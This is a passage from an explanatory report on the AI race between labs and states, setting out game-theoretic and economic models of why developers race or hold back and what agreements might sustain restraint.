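# Can Competing AI Developers Cooperate? Self-interest, Shared Value and Shifting Power in the AI Race

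## What the race is and what cooperation would mean

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A few companies lead it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The American and Chinese governments treat its outcome as a matter of national power. A developer is a company or state project that builds such systems, and a rival is another developer in the race. Racing means advancing capabilities as fast as possible, regardless of safety.

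In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. These observations are compatible because every developer would lose in a catastrophe, meaning an AI disaster that destroys all developers' stakes, whoever caused it, but each still gains by being ahead.

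### Why being first may pay

The most obvious prize is money. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Being early can also help a company protect its market position. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual ways: a company can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its competitors do.

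For a government, the prize is military and political as well. Askell and colleagues give the example of a developer whose tools for cyber attack and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. In the extreme case, the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow world domination. Some people therefore picture a race with a finishing line. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for a finishing line speculative and described an alternative, a perpetual race in which developers keep competing to stay ahead. Developers in a perpetual race still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

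A company that enters a market late can borrow from the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which may not exist in AI. If second place were nearly as good as first, a developer would have little reason to trade safety for speed.

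### What rivals could agree to

Debates about cooperation tend to run together several arrangements that ask for very different sacrifices.

Common safety standards are the least demanding form of cooperation. Rivals agree on tests that a system must pass before release, or on a minimum amount of safety work, and continue to compete on everything else. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses "cooperation" in this sense, to mean that developers take appropriate precautions while still competing.

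Rivals can also share safety findings. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear power industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. Observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

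Pacing goes further by limiting capability development to a speed that safety work can match, without necessarily stopping it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

A joint project would end the rivalry between the developers who join it. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise of this kind. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most work) before OpenAI does.

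Rivals can also share the gains without changing the speed of the race. They agree beforehand that the winner will pass part of the proceeds to the others, which narrows the gap between what the winner and the runner-up receive. Where cooperation produces more in total but leaves one party worse off, a transfer from the party that gains can also persuade the other to join.

An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to another. Someone who thinks a joint slowdown would deprive the public of useful products could still want rivals to exchange safety test results.

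### Shared value

Shared value is what rivals keep or lose together, namely survival and the benefits that reach those who do not win. A catastrophe would destroy both, but without one, a company that comes second still has customers, and its staff and investors still live in a world with better medicines and a larger economy.

In an invented example, a company values a safe victory at 100, a safe victory by its rival at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. It can guarantee that it finishes first by skipping its safety tests, but this carries a 70% risk of catastrophe. Winning that way is worth 30 on average, because the company has a 30% chance of getting 100. It would therefore do better to lose to a careful rival, which is worth 40.

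A lower risk or greater enmity could reverse the result. At a risk of 50%, the unsafe victory is worth 50 and the company should take the gamble. Enmity is how much worse a developer finds a rival's safe victory than its own. If the company values its rival's victory at 10 instead of 40, even a 70% risk looks worth taking. A government may be in that position if it expects a hostile state to use victory against it.

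The example makes the choice too easy because it offers a certain loss or a certain win. A real developer has to decide how fast to go while its rivals are deciding the same thing, so it can't be sure of either outcome. Game theory describes this kind of problem.

### Four games

A simple model of the race has two developers, each of which either cooperates by pacing or defects by racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), revised in 2025, gives the standard names for the four possible payoffs. Each player gets the reward (R) if both cooperate and the punishment (P) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff (T) and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff (S). The order in which a player ranks these four payoffs determines which game it is playing.

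In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival paces, the developer gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. A promise to pace does not help by itself, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

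The temptation payoff could fall from 5 to 3, for example if a developer that races alone runs a risk of catastrophe that reduces the value of winning.

| Stag hunt | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, with the order R > T > P > S. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a hare. A developer now prefers to pace if its rival paces and to race if its rival races. Both pacing and both racing are therefore equilibria, and both developers prefer the first. Neither is tempted to race if it trusts the other to pace, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the other will.

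That doubt can be enough to make a developer race. If the rival paces with probability q, pacing is worth 4q to the developer and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so pacing is better only when q is above two thirds. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both possibilities as equally likely, will race. Cooperation is even harder with more developers. Suppose there are five with the same payoffs, and a single racer is enough to spoil the result for those who pace. If each rival is 90% likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of the two thirds needed.

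The political scientist Kenneth Oye applied these games to relations between states, but warned that not every situation fits them. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) describes two situations in which there is no puzzle about cooperation. In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation (P > R), typically with the order T > P > R > S. If two governments each believe they are better off in an arms race than under arms control, neither has a reason to sign a treaty. In harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, as with the order R > S > T > P. A developer so convinced of the danger that it would refuse to race even against a racing rival needs no agreement to restrain it.

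Oye recommends that anyone who observes a conflict consider deadlock before asking why cooperation failed. That AI developers are racing does not prove they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since some of them may think the danger is small and prefer the race to cooperation. Two rivals may also see the game differently. If one sees a stag hunt and the other sees a deadlock, the first would be wrong to trust the second to cooperate.

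Much of the policy debate concerns ways to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues derive five aims from the table: raise the reward for mutual cooperation, reduce the loss to a developer that cooperates when others don't, reduce the gain from exploiting others, make clear how bad mutual defection is, and increase each side's confidence in the other. Market rules can serve some of these aims. OpenAI cites the European Union's restrictions on lead in electronics as an example. A manufacturer that had to give up lead solder to sell there had little to fear from a competitor that kept using it, because the competitor could not enter the same market.

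### Playing more than once

The tables describe a single choice, but developers meet again with every new model. Repetition matters because it makes room for retaliation.

Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma above is followed by another with probability d. Both developers adopt a severe rule, which is to pace until the other side races and then race forever. A developer that keeps pacing can expect a total of 4 + 4d + 4d² + …, or 4/(1 − d). One that races first gets 5 in that round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Pacing is worth more whenever d is greater than one third. In general, d must exceed (T − R)/(T − P), the immediate gain from racing divided by the gap between the temptation and punishment payoffs. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, even though each round is still a prisoner's dilemma.

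The rule can be more forgiving. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between computer programs that played the repeated game. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won both, but it finished fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication about twenty years later. Repetition also does not guarantee a good outcome, because unconditional defection by both sides is another equilibrium of the repeated game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

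According to Oye, retaliation works only if the players expect to keep dealing with each other, care enough about later rounds, and face much the same payoffs from one round to the next. He considers the last condition quite restrictive in practice. A state weighing a surprise attack is close to playing a single round, because a successful attack changes what the victim can do afterwards. A developer that expects its next system to give it a permanent lead is in a similar position, and Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. A known final round also undermines retaliation. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both sides cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

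Players must also be able to tell cooperation from defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner either confesses or keeps silent. The distinction is rarely that clear for governments. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over what counted as a breach of détente, and states cannot always detect violations of arms control agreements. If a developer can race unobserved, the threat of retaliation is much less of a deterrent.

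The debate over the AI race divides into four views. The most familiar is that self-interest leads rivals to race even though they would all be better off holding back. The second is that a large enough shared danger can make restraint in each developer's interest, as long as it trusts the others to hold back too. The third is that agreed restraint is itself harmful, because the public depends on competition between developers. The fourth is that shifting power breaks agreements, because a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself now to terms it will later want to revise.

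## The view that self-interest leads rivals to race

A developer that slows down alone gives up its lead and barely reduces the danger, because its rivals carry on. People can hold this view without thinking AI is safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of the argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

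Aschenbrenner applied this view to states in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thinks China is still a serious contender. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes at length to dispute it. He argues that two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. He also doubts that climate treaties have achieved much, though he considers climate a far easier problem.

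*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its ability to fire back deters an attack. As Ash understands them, people worried about AI safety believe that building a superintelligence amounts to using it. If they are right, a country that holds back from building one has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence could work only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50%.

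Officials may reason the same way. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

The argument's strength depends on how much a developer loses by slowing down and how much doing so reduces the danger. Researchers have built several formal models to estimate both.

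### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n developers to build the first powerful AI. Each developer's skill, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each developer chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. A less skilled developer can therefore compensate by taking fewer precautions.

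The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A developer with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no developer knows how skilled any developer is, including itself. Suppose every developer has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. Lowering it would have a benefit and a drawback.

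- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth se, because the project succeeds with probability s whoever wins, and the developer prefers its own success to a rival's by e.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster.

Developers keep cutting safety until the two are equal, which happens when se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, everyone takes full precautions. The formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

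| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two developers, µ = 1** | 50% | 0% |
| **Five developers, µ = 1** | 80% | 60% |
| **Five developers, µ = 2** | 60% | 20% |

Enmity raises the danger because it makes keeping a rival from winning more valuable. Additional developers also raise it. With five developers instead of two, each is less likely to win, so a developer that cuts safety is less likely to suffer from the risk it has added to its own project, while the benefit of cutting stays the same.

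The importance of skill has the opposite effect. When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a developer gains little by skimping on precautions. If µ is close to zero, whoever takes the most risk wins, and the only equilibrium is for no one to take precautions.

Adding developers can make the race safer or more dangerous. If each developer knows its own skill but not its rivals', only the less skilled ones take risks, and a less skilled developer is unlikely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, increasing the number of developers from two to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. At µ = 1, where skill matters less, the same increase raises the probability from 56% to 72%.

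Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also find that the danger is lowest when developers know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, which complicates the case for openness.

In the model, self-interest produces a dangerous race only for some values of µ and e, and nobody has measured either for real developers. In the first row of the table, two developers with moderate enmity take full precautions without any agreement between them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), who published the model in *AI & Society*, said its practical lessons depend on the results persisting in more realistic models.

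### What a month of delay is worth

Developers in that model choose how careful to be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) instead models developers that choose how fast to go, which is closer to the question of pacing. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

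Each developer has its own compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which doubles every six months. It decides at the start what share to devote to capability research. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

The hazard comes from having a powerful system in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both, so a slower developer reaches each level of capability better prepared but spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Gan calls the net benefit of delay the value of a month, V. V is how much one more month of delay by everyone reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard summed over the whole period).

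If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Four more symbols complete the model:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same payoff a month later.
- π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB).
- κ measures how much an early arrival helps in the contest for the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718).

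Suppose all N developers are moving at the same speed, and one of them considers taking an extra month.

1. Its own systems produce one Nth of the total hazard, so by waiting alone it reduces the cumulative hazard by V/N. This protects all the developers equally, but it counts only the benefit to itself.
2. It receives its payoff a month later, at a cost of r.
3. Its chance of winning the prize falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). As a proportion of its expected payoff, that loss is κ(N − 1)π/N.

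The developer waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A common rule binds every developer in the race, so they all wait together. The hazard then falls by the full V and nobody's odds of winning change. The only loss from waiting is r, so the condition becomes V ≥ r.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of delay reduces the hazard more when developers are moving fast than when they are moving slowly. Developers keep slowing down as long as V is above their hurdle, so those with a high hurdle stop sooner, while V is still large.

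### The numbers

Gan's main scenario has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle of 0.25% under a common rule. A developer in the race would refuse a month's delay that reduced the cumulative hazard by 8 percentage points, although the developers together would accept one that reduced it by about 0.27 percentage points.

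Three racing developers face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all of them took one more month, it would fall to about 73%. If only one did, it would fall to a little over 74%, which would raise that developer's expected payoff by about 2.75% because it would be more likely to survive to collect it. But its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Together, the worse odds and the month's wait would lower its expected payoff by the same 2.75%, so it has no reason to slow down.

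The gap between the two hurdles has large effects over the whole period:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing developers** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Two racing developers** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
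| **Four or five racing developers** | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the second row is extreme because it nearly stops capability research. The takeoff period ends after 69 months only because compute keeps doubling, so even a very small share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A government that would accept at most a year's delay could expect a much smaller benefit, a 47% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

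### More developers

In Gan's model, the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. It rises with each extra developer because each one is then responsible for a smaller part of the total hazard and has one more rival from which it could take the prize. With four developers, the race is as fast as the model allows, because all the compute not reserved for safety goes into research.

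This calculation assumes that adding developers raises the industry's total hazard only if they go faster. Gan also considers the case where each additional developer adds its own hazard. Individual developers may then slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in all the cases he calculates, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each company divides its share between speed and safety. When more companies share the same pool, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives.

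They also identify a critical number of companies, above which companies race even though achieving AGI no longer has a positive expected value for them but a negative one. Dziuda explained in an article about the work (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026) that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This would explain how the head of an AI company can warn of disaster while investing billions in development. Such a company would also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. The view that self-interest leads to racing is therefore an argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but someone who accepts it can still support a binding rule, unless they also share Aschenbrenner's belief that no treaty could hold.

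The number of companies affects which policies would help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that its effect on risk reverses at the critical number of companies. With few companies, extra resources may make the race safer because each can put more into safety as well as speed, so a tax on chips could do harm.

### One developer that holds back

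Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three developers commits to a slower pace and the other two respond in their own best interest.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the model, one developer's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. A developer that almost stopped its capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. The claim that a developer barely lowers the danger by slowing down alone is therefore too strong, even though the model otherwise supports the view.

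The sacrifice would be hard to justify to investors. Gan's payoff formula implies that the developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after allowing for the better chance of survival, while each rival's would roughly double. With milder restraint, at a research share of 10%, the developer's expected payoff would be only about 2% lower than in the race. The model leaves out the income the developer could earn in the meantime by serving customers with the spare compute, which might cover that smaller loss.

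In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one developer's restraint depends on the prize. A small amount of restraint makes them slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. The main scenario has three developers and Π equal to 3B, which is exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't react until the restraint is substantial. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect competitors to slow down when one company convincingly commits to safer development, which can leave every company better off.

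### How much of the race is due to the prize

Racing developers go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others. Gan estimates how much each factor contributes by removing them from the model one at a time.

If the prize went to a developer chosen by lottery, speed would no longer help. Research would fall to 0.33% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lower that chance to 6%. By this measure, competition for the prize accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

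If each developer is instead made to count all the hazard it creates while still competing for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest afterwards lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the total difference. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the difference.

The answer depends so much on the order because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same private gain, and winning the prize is the largest private gain in the model. Removing either cause would therefore greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe, even if the other remained. Halving the prize's share of the total value, from 50% to 25%, lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 49%. An agreement to share the winner's gains could have a similar effect. Gan also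 finds that publishing all capability research immediately would remove both causes.

Requiring more safety work is less effective because it doesn't end the race. If every developer has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The racing developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit.

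### What would weaken the view

Gan's results depend on inputs that nobody has observed. He takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the result as a scenario, not an estimate. He sets κ so that three racing developers spend half their compute on research. The racing hurdle of 8.3% therefore shows how much developers would have to care about the prize if the rest of the scenario were true, and is no evidence that real developers care that much.

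In a less dangerous scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%, and the racing hurdle is seven times the common-rule hurdle instead of 33 times. The contest then accounts for 44% of the difference on average, so most of it comes from the harm that developers ignore. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because discounting and the neglected harm would push developers beyond a 50% research share even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although he expects the risk from an all-out race to be higher than these general estimates.

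The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows with time, which is why slowing down helps. If that knowledge did not grow, each extra month would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and developers choosing a common rule would go no slower than they do in the race.

Perhaps the most important limitation of these models is that developers can't respond to what a rival does. Gan's developers choose a research share once and keep it for the whole takeoff period. Fudenberg and Koh note that developers in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also make a single decision that they can't revise. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. This is the reasoning of a prisoner's dilemma played once, without the threat of retaliation that can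 sustain restraint in a repeated game.

Retaliation would be no threat if a lead of a few months were permanent, as Aschenbrenner fears. But in Gan's main scenario, a developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize, so the others still have a good chance and plenty of time to react. If the contest is made twice as sensitive to speed, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner describes, the race reaches its maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. The case that racing is inevitable is therefore strongest if a short lead is decisive. If it isn't, ruling out retaliation makes cooperation look harder than it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can observe each other and change speed at any time, and mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if the danger is great enough.

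## The view that a shared danger can make restraint pay

A developer that races while its rivals hold back improves its chance of winning, but it also creates all the danger. If that danger is great enough, the race is a stag hunt, in which even a developer that cares only about itself does better to hold back when its rivals do.

People who hold this view don't deny that developers are racing now. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that developers say they are racing and act accordingly, but argues that going fast does not clearly serve even their own interests.

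### How great the danger has to be

Suppose that two developers each choose whether to build a superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. A developer that builds alone causes a catastrophe with probability p, at a cost of D to everyone. Otherwise it wins, which is worth W. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD on average. Holding back is at least as good if that figure is zero or less, which means that

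p ≥ W/(W + D).

Above this threshold, neither developer gains by building while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The threshold depends only on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to the value of winning | Lowest danger at which mutual restraint is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Equal** | 50% |
| **4 times** | 20% |
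| **9 times** | 10% |
| **19 times** | 5% |
| **99 times** | 1% |

Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence requires a chance of catastrophe well above 50% is therefore true only for someone who thinks the benefit of winning would be greater than the harm of a catastrophe.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because a developer can't lose to a rival that is holding back, but this does matter once the rival builds. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and in the model the chance of catastrophe is still p, as it is with one builder. Joining the race therefore adds no danger and gives a developer a 50% chance of winning. It should join at any p below 100%, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and below the threshold it is the only one.

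Restraint takes a lot of trust when the danger is just above the threshold. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. A developer facing a 12% danger of catastrophe should hold back only if it is about 81% sure that its rival will too. At a danger of 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure.

The model assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, joining the race would add to the danger. If each system independently has the same probability of causing a catastrophe, and the payoffs are the same as before, a developer should hold back whenever that probability is above 11%, even if it is certain that its rival is building. The model's assumption may therefore make cooperation look harder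 than it is.

### When AGI is coming anyway

Mutual restraint in that model means that nobody builds a superintelligence. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume instead that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and ask how carefully the countries will proceed. In their report for RAND, an American research organisation, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects precautions.

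The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. The country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt.

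For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 30%. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium if c is above 12. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium whatever the value of c, because once one country accelerates, both incur c and the other can only decide whether to compete on equal terms. The value of second place matters here, unlike in the simpler model, because one country always comes second.

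Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Both keep to the baseline pace until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats has a better chance than its rival only in the round before the rival responds. It still brings the full cost on itself, because AGI will now arrive by the accelerated route. If the countries' income in the meantime doesn't depend on their pace, the condition for restraint becomes

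c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. With h at 10%, c has to be above only 1.2 in the example, instead of 12. The threat is much weaker if AGI is likely to arrive before anyone can react, which brings h close to 100%. Restraint is easier if careful development earns more than racing does while the countries wait for AGI.

### Why governments might both prefer restraint

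Aschenbrenner's case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

A nuclear-armed state that expected a rival's project to destroy its ability to retaliate would have a reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories first. The project would also be difficult to keep secret, and if a competitor could steal the research, the leader would lose much of its lead. A system that could overwhelm every military would also be the worst system to lose control of. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve too fast for other states to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling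 it. Even a controllable system would give a handful of people the same advantage over their own country, which could end the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50%. This is why they think checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

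They also describe a case in which a government builds despite the danger. In this case, the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Building then cuts the chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 10%. The United States would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10%. Both governments could prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither trusted the other.

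The argument is strongest against people who believe AI would give the leader a decisive advantage. A government that expects a large but limited benefit from AI has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear that its rivals would go to war to stop it.

### Two companies that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that see each other's progress immediately. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve.

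There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe can happen at any moment, and the hazard either stays the same or rises as the company gets further ahead of safety. Pausing removes the danger only once safety catches up.

The companies care only about their profits, which a catastrophe would end permanently. A company with capability A₁, whose rival has capability A₂, earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) per unit of time. Its profit rises at the rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. If both companies race, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β. The companies discount future profits at the rate r.

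Suppose they start level, exactly at the safety threshold. If both keep to the speed of safety, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any danger. For each unit of initial profit, pacing is then worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster but they face a hazard λ, which lowers the value of future profits in the same way as discounting does. Racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

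If the hazard rises during the race, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Fudenberg and Koh call this the effective hazard.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff, pacing can't last, because either company could do better by racing, whatever the other did.

A higher cutoff determines whether a company that is slightly ahead should slow down when its rival never will. The leader can stay at the safe speed until the rival catches up, which removes the danger for a while. For each unit of time at that speed, the leader gives up 1 − g in capability, which lowers its profit at the rate (1 − g)α, but it avoids the hazard λ. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down for a time, and both companies racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

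| Effective hazard | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Yes | No |
| **Between the cutoffs** | Yes | Yes |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | No | Yes |

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Both companies would be 16% better off pacing than racing, yet racing is also an equilibrium.

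Suppose one company is at the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. If the follower also slows down, the leader gets 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to reciprocate.

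The required chance is low because the lead is small and the leader can start racing again if the follower doesn't reciprocate. If the hazard is constant, a company that is more than about 0.3 ahead should keep racing even if it is certain that its rival would reciprocate, because it would lose too much of its advantage by waiting.

### The threat that supports pacing

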